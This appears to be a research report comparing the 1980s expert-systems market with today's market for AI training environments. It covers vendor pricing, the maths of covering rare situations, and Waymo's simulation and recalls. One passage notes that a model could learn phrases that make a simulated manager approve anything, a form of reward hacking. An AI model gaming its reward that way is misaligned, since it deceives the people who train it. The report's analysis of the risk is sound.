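Upkeep is harder to blame for the vendors' collapse. Maintaining XCON was expensive, but Digital paid for that, and Teknowledge attributed its own losses to falling tool sales, price competition, and heavy spending on development and marketing. Upkeep may still have put off new customers. A former marketing director at Neuron Data, a rival tool seller, told Phillips that ordinary computing staff had to be able to maintain an AI product for it to be really successful, and that most of the early companies never came close to making one like that.

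Cuts in public funding hurt too, but probably came too late to start the slump. Researchers working on Star Wars, the American missile-defence programme, bought many Symbolics machines, and Graylin and colleagues link part of the company's fall to the loss of that money. But Symbolics was already losing money in 1986. *The Second AI Winter*, an unsigned history from KubeDojo, reports that expert-systems funding from DARPA, the American military's research agency, rose until 1988 and fell only in 1989 and 1990. That funding peaked at about $5 million a year, so it is weak evidence of what larger defence programmes were buying.

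### What survived

Rule-based programs kept working inside ordinary business software. The US Treasury's financial-crime unit built a system for detecting money laundering with Neuron Data's tool, whose technology later passed to Fair Isaac, the credit-scoring company. American Express used an Inference tool to build a program that helped staff decide whether to approve card purchases. Productivity savings alone earned the company an annual return of 45 to 67 percent on its investment.

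Computerworld's *AI burnout* (1994) reported that AI features had spread through everyday applications. By then, vendors had learned to avoid the AI label. Phillips reported an industry joke that a program stopped being AI once it worked, and found that former expert-system companies were selling software for customer service, network management and business rules.

### What environments cost

Environment vendors negotiate prices privately, so the best figures come from Barber and Denain's interviews around the start of 2026. The figure for a simple website clone comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis.

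| Item | Reported price |
|---|---|
| Most tasks | $200 to $2,000 each |
| Unusually complex software-engineering task | up to about $20,000 |
| Clone of a simple website | about $20,000 |
| Detailed clone of a product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| Contract with a lab | often six or seven figures a quarter |

An exclusive deal costs four to five times as much as a non-exclusive one, which lets the vendor sell the same material to other labs. A vendor needs four or five non-exclusive sales to match the revenue from one exclusive sale, and few vendors have that many customers. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, written for SemiAnalysis, Kourabi and Dylan Patel (2026) counted more than 35 environment companies. Almost all were at the earliest stage of funding, with fewer than 20 employees and at most three main customers.

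The labs have worked to keep the environment market a buyer's market. Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic uses more than a dozen vendors and probably wants environments to become a commodity that many companies can supply cheaply. OpenAI buys from fewer vendors but is building its own team to produce human data. One founder told Barber and Denain that labs in general were doing substantially more of this work themselves.

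Investors have kept funding environment vendors. Patronus AI raised $50 million in June 2026. *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026) reports that Bespoke announced its funding in July, with some of the money coming from people who work at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In October, Plato raised $16 million to pay professionals to recreate their own jobs as simulations. *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices where AI agents learn* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that the training company micro1 plans to spend $1 billion on company data for building similar environments. Funding rounds are weak evidence that a business will last, though. Teknowledge reported a loss little more than a year after its successful share sale.

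### Is a task worth thousands of dollars?

Much of the case for expensive environments rests on an estimate by Mechanize, which sells them, that a lab spends $2,400 on computing for each task. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) expected a model to produce about 500,000 tokens, or short pieces of text, in a typical attempt by mid-2026. At $15 per million tokens, the price xAI charged customers for Grok 4 in 2025, one attempt costs $7.50. A group of 64 attempts costs $480, and using the task in five training runs brings the total to $2,400.

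They conclude that saving money on the task itself makes little sense. If a $100 task has a bad grader, the lab wastes $2,400 on computing. In August 2025, they predicted that labs would pay a few thousand dollars per task within about a year.

Mechanize's estimate of $2,400 over the life of a task is probably too high for most tasks. It assumes 500,000 tokens per attempt, a projection based on transcripts growing fivefold in a year. Attempts at leading tasks averaged about 100,000 tokens when Mechanize wrote, which gives $480. The price of tokens also includes the seller's margin, and the computing itself could easily cost a third as much. Mechanize uses the full price because a lab that trains on its computers can't rent them out, but this holds only if the lab could have found customers for all that capacity. Many tasks are also much shorter than the hardest coding tasks. If an attempt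 costs between $0.10 and $1, 320 attempts cost between $32 and $320.

If the estimate is lower, a weaker form of the argument still holds. A lab should pay for a sound grader whenever a bad one would waste more than the repair costs, but that doesn't mean it should spend as much on each task as on the computing. If $500 buys a sound and useful task, spending another $1,900 is worth it only if it makes the task better. The interviewees' usual range about halfway through the forecast year was $200 to $2,000, mostly below what Mechanize expected by the end of that year.

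### How the two markets compare

Environment vendors have far fewer potential buyers than sellers of expert-system tools had. Inference, one of those sellers, had licensed its main tool to about 300 firms by 1989, according to INPUT's *Addendum on Market Perception of Inference Corp* (1989). An environment startup may depend on two or three labs. Suppose three labs each pay a startup $500,000 a quarter, or $6 million a year in total, and its staff and outside experts cost $4.5 million a year. If one lab leaves and those costs stay the same, the startup goes from a yearly profit of $1.5 million to a loss of $500,000.

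Vendors in both industries have lost major sources of revenue. Applied Expert Systems, which made financial-planning software, saw its annual revenue fall from $8 or $9 million to $2 million when the insurer Travelers withdrew. Scale AI, which supplied training data to most of the leading labs, had revenue of over $1.4 billion in 2024. After Meta bought 49 percent of the company in 2025, several other labs largely stopped using it because they didn't want Meta to see what data they were requesting.

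Environment vendors face different substitutes than Symbolics did, but the threat is just as serious. Symbolics lost to computers that other companies were improving for other customers. An environment vendor competes with dozens of similar startups, the labs' own staff and free collections such as the one run by Prime Intellect, and may eventually compete with AI models that build environments. Vendors of detailed clones are safer than vendors of simple websites, because a poor copy of Slack can't replace a good one.

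Reuse helps the labs more than the vendors. A seller of expert-system tools could earn maintenance fees from existing customers and charge again for each copy of a finished system. A lab typically buys a website clone once and keeps it for later models. The blogger andersonbcdefg argues that an environment's value falls towards zero once models have learned what it teaches, so vendors are as disposable as the low-paid workers who used to label data. This argument is persuasive for any single environment but less so for the whole market, because a lab whose models have mastered their tasks needs harder ones. A vendor can survive, but only if it keeps producing harder tasks.

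That makes expertise more important than the finished product, as it was in the 1980s. Brian McCune, another of the pioneers at the museum's meeting, said the tool companies' real asset was people who could build and tune knowledge bases for hard problems, rather than the tools themselves. Today this expertise is scattered. The labs know most about training, software companies know their own products, and the specialists who write tasks are often contractors whom any vendor or lab can hire. A vendor can offer skill at finding these specialists, managing them and catching their mistakes. Barber and Denain's interviewees thought this was the hardest part of the work, so it may be worth paying for. That would favour large firms such as Surge and Mercor over a startup with a few good clones.

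Many of today's environment startups will therefore probably fail or be acquired by larger companies, even if environment scaling works very well. A lab that brings the work in-house still believes in the method, just as DuPont still believed in expert systems when it gave its chemists cheap tools to build them. The number of bankruptcies would be weak evidence of whether models are learning general skills.

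Commercial success among vendors would not prove that the method works, either. Symbolics had its highest product sales in fiscal 1986, when few expert systems were in regular use and some of its customers didn't know what to do with their machines. An environment vendor gets paid when it delivers a task, whether or not training on that task improves the model at others. The labs' total spending on environments, including on their own staff, would be a better sign of what they believe about the method. But spending could rise either because each environment improves the models a lot or because each improves them so little that the labs need many more.

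## How much does each added scenario buy when rare situations never run out?

An added environment helps little if it prepares a model for situations that rarely come up. Builders tend to cover common situations first, so each further scenario (one more situation the system has practised) usually helps less than the last. Halving the share of the work that the system hasn't practised might take twice as many scenarios or 32 times as many, depending on how much of the work consists of rare situations. Both figures assume that practising one situation teaches nothing about any other, so a model that generalizes may need far fewer.

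### Covering a long tail

Suppose a company sorts the requests its accounts department receives into types and ranks them from most to least common. In many collections, an item's frequency falls roughly as a power of its rank. *Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) gives the words in a text as an example. If the requests follow this pattern, the *k*-th most common type has probability proportional to *k* to the power −α. If α is 2, the tenth type is a hundredth as common as the first. If α is 1.2, it is about a sixteenth as common, so rare types make up much more of the total. With an endless list of types, α must be above 1, or the probabilities could not add up to 1.

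Suppose a builder covers the *K* most common types. The next *K* types each have a probability of roughly *K* to the power −α, so together they account for a share of about *K* to the power −(α − 1). The types beyond rank 2*K* make the uncovered share larger but don't change how it shrinks as *K* grows. To halve the uncovered share, the builder has to multiply *K* by 2 to the power 1/(α − 1), which is 2 when α is 2, 4 when α is 1.5 and 32 when α is 1.2.

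A self-driving company can't work down a ranked list, because nobody has one. Its cars record whatever they meet, which is mostly ordinary driving they have already recorded many times. After *n* random samples, the company will have seen most types with a probability above 1/*n* and few of the rarer ones, so its collection reaches to about rank *n* to the power 1/α. Substituting this rank for *K* gives an unseen share that falls as *n* to the power −(1 − 1/α). Hutter derives the same result for a program that memorises every example and can't handle anything else. Halving the unseen share now takes 4, 8 or 64 times as many samples, always twice the multiple for a ranked list.

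The table adds the shares themselves, calculated for an endless list of types.

| α | Left after the commonest 1,000 types | Left after the commonest 10,000 | Scenarios needed to halve it | Unseen after 10,000 random samples | Samples needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.06% | 0.006% | 2 times as many | 0.7% | 4 times as many |
| 1.5 | 2.4% | 0.8% | 4 times | 4.4% | 8 times |
| 1.2 | 22% | 14% | 32 times | 24% | 64 times |

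At $1,000 per scenario and α = 1.5, a builder would spend $1 million on the 1,000 most common types, $3 million more to halve the remaining 2.4 percent, and another $12 million to halve it again. With α = 1.2, the first halving would cost $31 million and the second almost $1 billion.

Individual scenarios start to look worthless while the rarer ones still add up to a meaningful share of requests. At α = 1.5, the thousandth most common type accounts for about one request in 80,000, but all the rarer types together account for about one in 40.

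*Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (Novikov, 2026) contrasts this with a world in which a fixed number of situations are all equally common. If there are 1,000 of them, the unseen share halves with every 700 or so extra samples, however small it already is. Novikov concludes that the shape of a learning curve depends mainly on how often different situations occur, and less on the learner. If so, diminishing returns from new environments wouldn't show a fault in the learning method. They also wouldn't prove that a long tail is the cause, because Novikov finds that three different mechanisms produce curves of the same shape.

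Novikov's model also allows for forgetting. Suppose that each time a situation comes up, a learner that can't handle it has a 90 percent chance of learning how, and a learner that can handle it has a 10 percent chance of forgetting how. Coverage then levels off at 90 percent, however long the learner practises.

### Estimating the unseen share

The Good–Turing method estimates the unseen share without requiring α. The estimate is the number of types that appear exactly once in a random sample, divided by the sample size. If a company sorts 1,000 randomly chosen requests by type and 120 of them are the only one of their type, the next request has about a 12 percent chance of being a type not in the sample. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed the method from their codebreaking work in the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953.

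This works because we can treat each of the 1,000 requests in turn as if it had arrived last. A request would then have been new only if no other request in the sample was of the same type, which is true of 120 of them.

Repeating the estimate with a larger sample also gives a rough value for α. If the unseen share falls from 12 percent after 1,000 requests to 6 percent after 8,000, it halves when the number of requests grows eightfold, which corresponds to α = 1.5.

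The method needs a random sample of real work. A vendor can't apply it to a collection of tasks its own staff invented, because no one can tell from such a collection how often real requests fall outside it. The estimate also depends on how finely the company divides its types. If a refund in euros and a refund in dollars count as different types, more types will appear only once and the estimate will rise, even though a competent clerk may see no real difference between them.

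### Koopman's argument about driving

After some 30 years of work on self-driving safety, Phil Koopman argues in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that there are too many rare road situations for companies to catch them all. He had already warned in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that a heavy tail of rare situations could keep the simplest way of improving a car from working, which is to drive it until something goes wrong, fix the problem and repeat.

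Suppose a car fails once in 10,000 miles. If ten equally common defects cause all the failures, fixing nine of them removes 90 percent of the failures. If a million equally rare defects cause them, each one causes a failure once in 10 billion miles. Fixing 1,000 of these takes over a hundred times as much work as fixing the nine, but removes only 0.1 percent of the failures, too few for passengers to notice.

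*Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) adds that rare situations can arrive together, because of the weather, the date or a public event. A company that expects to see one failure and fix its cause before the next might face hundreds in an afternoon. The same can happen in an accounts department when a tax rule changes and every invoice needs unfamiliar treatment at once.

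Koopman thinks a self-driving car can leave some rare situations unhandled, as long as companies catch enough of them for people to accept the remaining risk. He thinks that is easily a decade away, if it is possible at all. Meanwhile, the cars contact remote staff when they are uncertain what to do. This helps only if a car detects its own uncertainty, and Koopman points out that machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in rare situations.

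The million equally rare defects are an extreme case. If failure frequencies follow a power law, the earliest fixes remove the most common failures and help a great deal, even if later ones help less and less. Self-driving cars have also done better than the argument might suggest. Waymo reports that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, with 82 percent fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Over that distance, the cars must have met many situations nobody had prepared them for. Perhaps most of these were harmless, or the software generalized to them, or remote staff helped. Crash counts alone can't distinguish between these explanations, but they show that a driving system can be much safer than human drivers before anyone has covered every rare situation.

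### Proving that failures are rare

Even a company that had fixed every dangerous defect would struggle to prove it. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that their death rate is no higher than human drivers'. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013.

Call the human death rate per mile *F*. A car exactly as dangerous as human drivers has a probability of 1 − *F* of completing a mile without a death, and a probability of (1 − *F*)ⁿ of completing *n* miles without one. If this second probability is only 5 percent, a record of *n* miles without a death is good evidence that the car is no more dangerous than people. This is what 95 percent confidence means here. The required distance therefore satisfies

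(1 − *F*)ⁿ = 0.05, or *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *F*),

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a very small *F*, ln(1 − *F*) is almost exactly −*F*, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so *n* is about 3/*F*. With *F* = 0.0000000109, that comes to 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same test for injuries takes only 3.9 million miles.

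The 275 million miles are a minimum because they assume that nobody dies during the test. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Proving a small improvement takes far more driving. If the cars were 20 percent safer than human drivers, a company would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80 percent chance of showing that they were safer at all.

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are close to Kalra and Paddock's figure but don't establish how its fatality rate compares with that of human drivers. Their calculation requires that no deaths occur over that distance, and it uses a national rate for all roads and vehicles, whereas Waymo's comparison covers surface streets in five metropolitan areas. Serious injuries are common enough to measure. Waymo's figures imply that its cars had about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about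 58.

The same arithmetic applies to spreadsheets. To show with 95 percent confidence that a model gets fewer than 1 in 100 pivot tables wrong, a lab needs about 300 correct ones in a row. For fewer than 1 in 1,000, it needs about 3,000. The lab can run these attempts in parallel, so the evidence is far easier to gather than on the road. But the result covers only the kind of work the tasks came from. A model could pass 3,000 tasks from a vendor's collection and still fail often in an office whose requests the vendor never saw.

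### What generalization changes

In the coverage formulas, each situation must be learned separately, much as an expert system needed a separate rule for each exception. Novikov lists the lack of transfer and generalization as a limitation of the model.

Suppose requests to an accounts department vary in ten ways, including the currency, the date format and the kind of customer, and each factor has five possible values. There are 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combinations, but only 50 factor values. If each factor affects the work in the same way whatever the others are, a model that learns to handle the 50 values can handle every combination. Each request contains one value of every factor, so five well-chosen requests would include all 50. The model would need more than five requests to work out which factor caused which difficulty, but far fewer than 9.8 million.

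Interactions between factors make this harder. Koopman gives the example of a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and drive on. If the person is a construction worker holding up the sign, the car has to wait until the worker turns it round. Any decent training set contains people, poles and stop signs, but a car that has learned about each separately can still get this wrong. In an office, a refund in euros and a correction to last year's accounts may each be routine, but when a euro refund belongs in last year's accounts, someone has to decide which exchange rate to use.

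The number of things to learn depends on how many factors interact at once. There are 1,125 pairs of values to learn if the right response can depend on any two factors together, and 15,000 triples if it can depend on any three. These numbers are manageable, especially since every request contains 45 pairs and 120 triples. A model has to learn all 9.8 million cases only if the effect of each factor on the right response depends on all nine others.

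A huge number of combinations doesn't make a task unlearnable. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, observe that the data needed often grows exponentially with the number of factors. Yet they note that deep learning has produced superhuman players of Go, a game with far more positions than any program could visit. They attribute the remaining difficulty in driving partly to the rarity of dangerous events, because most recordings contain little information about them.

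When a model can infer the rules behind its examples, its learning curve may also have a different shape. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) describes artificial data generated by several layers of rules. A network's performance on this data depends on how many rules it can infer from the examples, so performance improves slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off. Experiments with image-recognition networks confirmed this. Small gains from the first few hundred environments would therefore not rule out larger gains later.

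Generalization helps most when the tail is heavy. If a model succeeds in 90 percent of the situations it has never practised, it fails in only a tenth of the uncovered share. To get the same reduction by adding scenarios, a builder would need 10 times as many at α = 2, 100 times as many at α = 1.5 and 100,000 times as many at α = 1.2.

This would be a large but one-time gain. If the success rate stays at 90 percent, halving the remaining failures at α = 1.5 still takes 4 times as many scenarios. Each new environment keeps its value only if the success rate in unpractised situations rises as the collection grows. The 90 percent may also be too high for the rarest situations, which probably have less in common with anything the model has practised. A lab can measure this success rate by testing the model in environments kept out of training, but only for situations that somebody has thought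 of building.

### What is missing for office work

Researchers have begun to measure rare driving behavior. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) fits a form of power law to recordings of human-driven and autonomous vehicles from several continents, including rare dangerous events. Simulations based on this fit give crash rates consistent with real statistics. The fit describes how vehicles behave rather than how many types of situation exist, so it doesn't supply a value of α for the formulas above.

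Nobody appears to have published a value of α for office work, or a Good–Turing estimate of how much real office work falls outside the environments that labs already own. There is no agreed way to divide office work into types. Nobody seems to know how many factors usually interact in an office task, how quickly models' success rates fall as tasks become rarer, or whether mistakes do the most harm in the rarest tasks.

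AI companies could estimate some of these quantities from their customers' requests, though customers may not give a model work they expect it to get wrong. Until someone makes these estimates, a lab with scenarios for the 10,000 most common types of office task can't tell whether it has left out 0.006 percent of the work or 14 percent.

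## Could simulation supply the rare situations that driving could not?

A self-driving company can build a rare situation in a simulator instead of waiting for it to turn up on the road. Simulation has given Waymo's software far more practice with dangerous situations than its cars could safely have had. But a company still needs real driving to find out which situations its simulator lacks and whether the simulated ones are realistic.

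### From recorded drives to invented ones

In a safety report, Waymo (2017) describes how its engineers rebuilt in software a junction in Mesa, Arizona, where a flashing yellow arrow lets cars turn left if they can find a gap in the oncoming traffic. Each new version of the driving program could then practise the turn thousands of times. The engineers also varied the speed of the oncoming cars and the timing of the lights, a technique they called fuzzing, and added people who were not in the original scene, such as joggers zigzagging across the street.

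Waymo staff acted out other situations at a 91-acre mock city in California. They jumped out of canvas bags and portable toilets at the roadside, lay on skateboards and threw stacks of paper in front of the sensors. By 2017 this work had produced more than 20,000 simulated scenarios, some of which a car might meet only once in hundreds of thousands of miles. Waymo also took ideas from police accident databases, dashcam recordings of crashes and experts' knowledge, according to The Robot Report.

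The basic flaw in replaying a recorded drive is that other road users can't react to what the car does differently. If new software brakes earlier than the old version did, the recorded car behind carries on as before and may drive through the simulated one. Waymo's *Off road, but not offline* (2020) describes simulated road users that respond to the car's new position, and artificial sensor data for what the car would detect from there.

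Waymo (2017) reports over 2.5 billion simulated miles for 2016. The total passed 15 billion by April 2020 and 20 billion by August 2021. Waymo (2021) reports a little over 20 million miles on public roads by the later date, or about one real mile for every thousand simulated. These totals are weak evidence of coverage, since a simulator can run the same junction many times.

In February 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced a world model, a neural network that generates what the car's cameras and lidar (which measures distances with laser light) would record as it drives. Waymo built it on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. It can therefore produce scenes that Waymo's cars have never recorded, such as a tornado, an elephant or a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it. An engineer can describe a scene in words or send the car down a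 different route from the recorded one. Older methods, which reconstructed a scene from recordings, produced broken images when the new route differed too much from the original.

Waymo also uses simulation for reinforcement learning. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how a program called the Critic evaluates the driving, and the driving software receives rewards or penalties for its actions. A language model's training environment works in much the same way, with a grader in the Critic's role. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) warns that without a good Critic the driving software risks "grading its own homework". Some of that risk remains because Waymo derives the driving software, the simulator and the Critic from the same model, so all three could share its mistakes. A separate program in the car checks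 each planned path against physical limits and traffic laws.

### The curse of rarity

Even with unlimited simulated miles, software learns slowly if most of them are uneventful. Liu and Feng call this the "curse of rarity".

Suppose one moment of driving in a million is dangerous. For each moment, the learning algorithm estimates how it should adjust the network. The estimates from the safe moments should average out to zero, but early in training each one contains a random error, because the network starts with random weights. When the algorithm adds up a million estimates, the errors partly cancel, leaving a total error about 1,000 times as large as a single one (the square root of a million). This total error hides the one useful estimate. If the algorithm ignores the safe moments, the adjustment is the same on average, but the error is about 1,000 times smaller.

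The algorithm needs near-misses as well as crashes. With only crashes, it would have no successes to compare them with, much as a model learns nothing from a group of 64 attempts that all fail.

### The dense-learning experiment

Rarity also makes testing slow. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Nature, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues at the University of Michigan wanted to measure a self-driving system's crash rate without waiting for crashes to happen in ordinary traffic.

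In the basic experiment, the system drove 400 metres per test on a simulated two-lane highway, among cars that behaved like the human drivers in a large set of recordings. It crashed about once in 6.3 million tests. Estimating that rate to within 30 percent, with 90 percent confidence, takes about 30 crashes, or about 190 million tests.

Feng and colleagues made the traffic more hostile. Their software picked out the car that posed the greatest threat, and a neural network set the probability that this car would make a dangerous move, such as cutting in. The other cars drove normally. The system now crashed about once in 310 tests, or 20,000 times as often. To recover the true rate, the researchers gave each crash a weight:

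crash rate ≈ (1/*n*) × the sum of *P*/*q* over all crashes,

where *n* is the number of tests, *P* is the probability of that exact course of events in normal traffic, and *q* is its probability in the hostile traffic. A crash that the network had made 20,000 times as likely therefore counted as one 20,000th of a crash.

On average, the researchers needed 91,000 tests, about 2,100 times fewer than before. The saving was smaller than 20,000-fold because some crashes counted for much more than others, so an equally precise estimate took more crashes. The 91,000 tests would have produced about 290 crashes, compared with the 30 needed when all crashes count equally.

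"Dense" refers to how the researchers trained the network that controlled the traffic. In a simpler experiment, a network controlled the eight cars nearest to the tested one and earned 20 points for each crash it caused. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed. The researchers then removed the 99.3 percent of the data that was not safety-critical, and the network learned to cause crashes. In one crash, three cars boxed in the tested car.

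They also tested a real Lincoln on two Michigan tracks, surrounded by virtual traffic. To reach the same precision, they needed 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, whereas they would have needed more than 20 million on each in normal traffic. The track tests used a simplified traffic model, so this reduction of over 100,000-fold is less impressive than it looks. The simulator also sent the virtual cars' positions to the Lincoln by radio, so the tests did not show whether its cameras and lidar would have detected them. The study as a whole varied the traffic and road shape but left out weather and temporary changes such as roadworks.

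A more basic limit is that the weights recover only the crash rate in the researchers' model of traffic. An event that happens on real roads but has zero probability in the model adds nothing to the estimate, however many tests they run.

Feng and colleagues left it to future work to train driving software with their method. In 2022, Liu and Feng described companies as stuck in a "dilemma zone", in which their cars weren't safe enough to deploy widely but couldn't become safe enough without the data that wide deployment would provide. Waymo has since left that zone. It used to rely heavily on data from human drivers, but by December 2025 its cars had driven much further without a human driver than with one. In October 2026, the Chinese site Sina Auto reported that the chief executive of Alphabet, Waymo's parent company, had put the total at more than 300 million miles.

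Rare events are much easier to make common in office environments. If one invoice in 10,000 is fraudulent, the builder can make half of them fraudulent. But a model that practises on those invoices may start to flag honest suppliers. To correct for this as the Michigan team did, the builder would have to know how often fraud occurs, and nobody has measured the frequency of most rare office events. The critical moments are also harder to find. On a road, software can estimate from positions and speeds whether a crash is likely within the next second, but a costly accounting error may come from an email the accountant misread a week earlier.

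### Simulated sensors and cloned software

A driving simulator has to reproduce both where everything is and what the sensors would record. Waymo's *Simulation City* (2021) describes simulating raindrops on the sensors, fading light and solar glare. The world model can produce a much wider range of conditions, but the rarer a scene is, the less real data there is to check it against. Waymo can compare a simulated wet street with many real ones, but it presumably has few lidar recordings of elephants to compare with a simulated elephant.

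Simulated office environments can be much more realistic than driving simulators, because builders can often copy software exactly but can only approximate rain. A coding environment can contain the actual repository, programming language and tests, so the model gets the same error messages in training as it would at work.

However, builders can't always get a copy of a commercial web application, and a clone they write themselves will have its own bugs. Suppose a cloned spreadsheet treats dates typed as text like real dates. A model trained in it never has to convert them, so its monthly totals may be wrong in the real program. If the clone often freezes, the model may learn to reload the page after every click, which wastes time everywhere else. A software company could avoid such bugs by supplying a test copy of its own product.

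The model may also receive different information in training than it will on the job. In Barber and Denain's example, a model training on an Airbnb clone gets a structured description of the page, which does little to prepare it for a job where it gets only a screenshot.

### Simulated drivers and colleagues

The standard simulated drivers in SUMO, the traffic simulator that Feng and colleagues used, follow rules designed to prevent crashes. That made them useless for measuring crash rates, so the researchers replaced them with models based on recordings of real drivers. Even a good model may not be accurate enough. Liu and Feng point out that an error of 1 in 10,000 in the probability of a behaviour is negligible for most purposes, but not when the dangerous events have a probability of about 1 in a million.

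Waymo uses tailgating to show why a simulator needs realistic proportions of different driver behaviors. Most tailgaters brake in time, but a few are distracted and don't. If the simulator has too few distracted drivers, the software may learn that it can safely brake hard in front of anyone. If it has too many, the software may become so cautious that it holds up traffic. Waymo can compare the simulated proportions with what its cars record every day.

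Colleagues and customers are harder to simulate than drivers. Barber and Denain found growing interest in environments where the model exchanges several messages with a user, who can be played by another language model. A simulated colleague who answers every question immediately, correctly and in full is as unrealistic as a simulated driver who never crashes. When the analyst in the pivot-table example asks why the northern region's figures look so good, a real colleague there might be on leave or might not want head office to know. A model could also learn which phrases get a simulated manager to approve anything, which is another form of reward hacking.

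A company's email archive would make the simulation more realistic, but it has the same flaw as a recorded drive, because it shows only how people replied to the messages they received, not how they would have answered different ones. A builder can copy a company's software and files exactly, but can only approximate its staff and the way they work together.

### Situations nobody included

Fuzzing changes a situation somebody has already chosen, and an engineer has to think of a scene before describing it to a world model. A world model could also generate scenes at random, but someone would still have to work out which were realistic and required a different response.

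In June 2026, Waymo recalled almost 4,000 robotaxis after some had driven past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). The software could not recognise these zones and closures, according to ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). In November, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles because robotaxis had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

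California had barred Waymo from its freeways days earlier. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a robotaxi that tried to pass a Highway Patrol cruiser during a traffic break, in which an officer weaves slowly across the lanes to hold back the traffic behind. Changing the speed of ordinary cars in a simulator would hardly ever produce such a situation.

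The public reports don't show what Waymo's simulator contained. The company had dealt with roadworks of some kind by 2017, when it described how its software responded to a lane closed by construction. The simulator may have lacked particular versions of the problem, such as a closed ramp approached at freeway speed, or it may have included them and the software may still not have learned the right response.

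Practice on a known problem doesn't always solve it, either. Waymo updated its software in November 2025 because its cars had been passing stopped school buses. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the American road-safety agency NHTSA opened an inquiry a year later into whether the update had worked, since most of the reported incidents had happened after it. Waymo's cars were also driving more by then, so incidents could have risen even if the update helped.

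Waymo says that no amount of simulation can reproduce the range of situations its cars meet when they drive without a human driver. The company has a commercial reason to stress this, because its driverless mileage is hard for competitors to match, but the recalls support the claim. The Critic therefore also searches records of real drives for poor driving. For each case the Critic finds, Waymo generates a better response, trains the software on it and tests the result in simulation before updating the cars.

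An AI company could do the same with office work by turning its model's failures for customers into new training tasks. Barber and Denain note that Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, can already build tasks from its users' data. The failures are hard to notice, though. Police can see a car in a closed lane, but if a model overlooks that the northern region's figures look too good, the customer still gets a tidy spreadsheet and may have no reason to report a problem.

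## What does it cost to take robotaxis into a new city?

Robotaxi companies expand mostly one city at a time. Waymo offered public rides in three cities at the start of 2025 and in 15 by late October 2026. It doesn't publish what a launch costs, but the dates show that launches have become much faster. Adding a new kind of road has proved harder than adding a new city. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 and has since had to stop them twice.

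### Where a robotaxi may drive

An operational design domain is the set of conditions that a driving system is designed to handle. The standard definition, in BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), covers weather, geography, time of day, and features of the roads and traffic. One domain might be all the surface streets in 50 square miles of Dallas, at any hour, except during floods and ice storms.

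Under safety guidance from the University of York, a developer has to show that the car drives safely inside its domain, detects when the domain's conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. A car with a person at the wheel can hand over control, but a driverless robotaxi usually has to stop somewhere out of the way. A developer who can't show all this should narrow the domain. MYCIN's domain was narrow too, but the program couldn't detect when a case fell outside it.

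A robotaxi's operating domain can shrink from one day to the next. On 23 November 2026, Waymo suspended its Bay Area service because of storms, then gradually restarted it two days later, according to the forecasting site FutureSearch. California's new rules also let emergency officials close an area to driverless cars, and cars already inside must leave, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

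### The launch sequence

Waymo begins in a new place with people driving. In Germany, for example, it planned to start by mapping the streets and testing with specialist drivers at the wheel, according to AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026). During supervised driving, the software controls the car while a specialist sits ready to take over. According to Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025), the company compares the results with an established baseline to find what is unusual about the city, then adjusts the software where necessary.

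The specialist then leaves the car, and at first only employees ride in it. Waymo then invites some of the people who have signed up, and finally lets anyone with the app hail a ride. The order was slightly different in San Francisco, where members of the public rode with a specialist on board for six months before employees began riding without one.

CleanTechnica's *Waymo Discusses How It Knows When Robotaxis Are Safe To Deploy* (2025) reports that Waymo checks its system against twelve acceptance criteria before each expansion into a new area. Waymo does the same for new vehicle models and for software updates that affect safety. In 2026 it put specialists back behind the wheel to test its software in the Hyundai Ioniq 5, although the same generation of software was already driving other cars with nobody at the wheel.

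### How far Waymo has got

The ride figures below are Waymo's own. Those for April 2025 and March 2026 are from Levin's *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*, and the February figure is from Waymo's *Accelerating our global growth*. The fleet counts for June and November come from safety recalls. The September count is from Herger's *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (2026), which reproduces figures compiled by Bloomberg.

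| Date | Cities open to the public | Cars | Paid rides per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 3 | – | 50,000 |
| April 2025 | 4 | – | 250,000 |
| Early February 2026 | 6 | – | over 400,000 |
| Late March 2026 | 10 | – | 500,000 |
| June 2026 | 11 | 3,871 | – |
| September 2026 | 14 | at least 3,800 | – |
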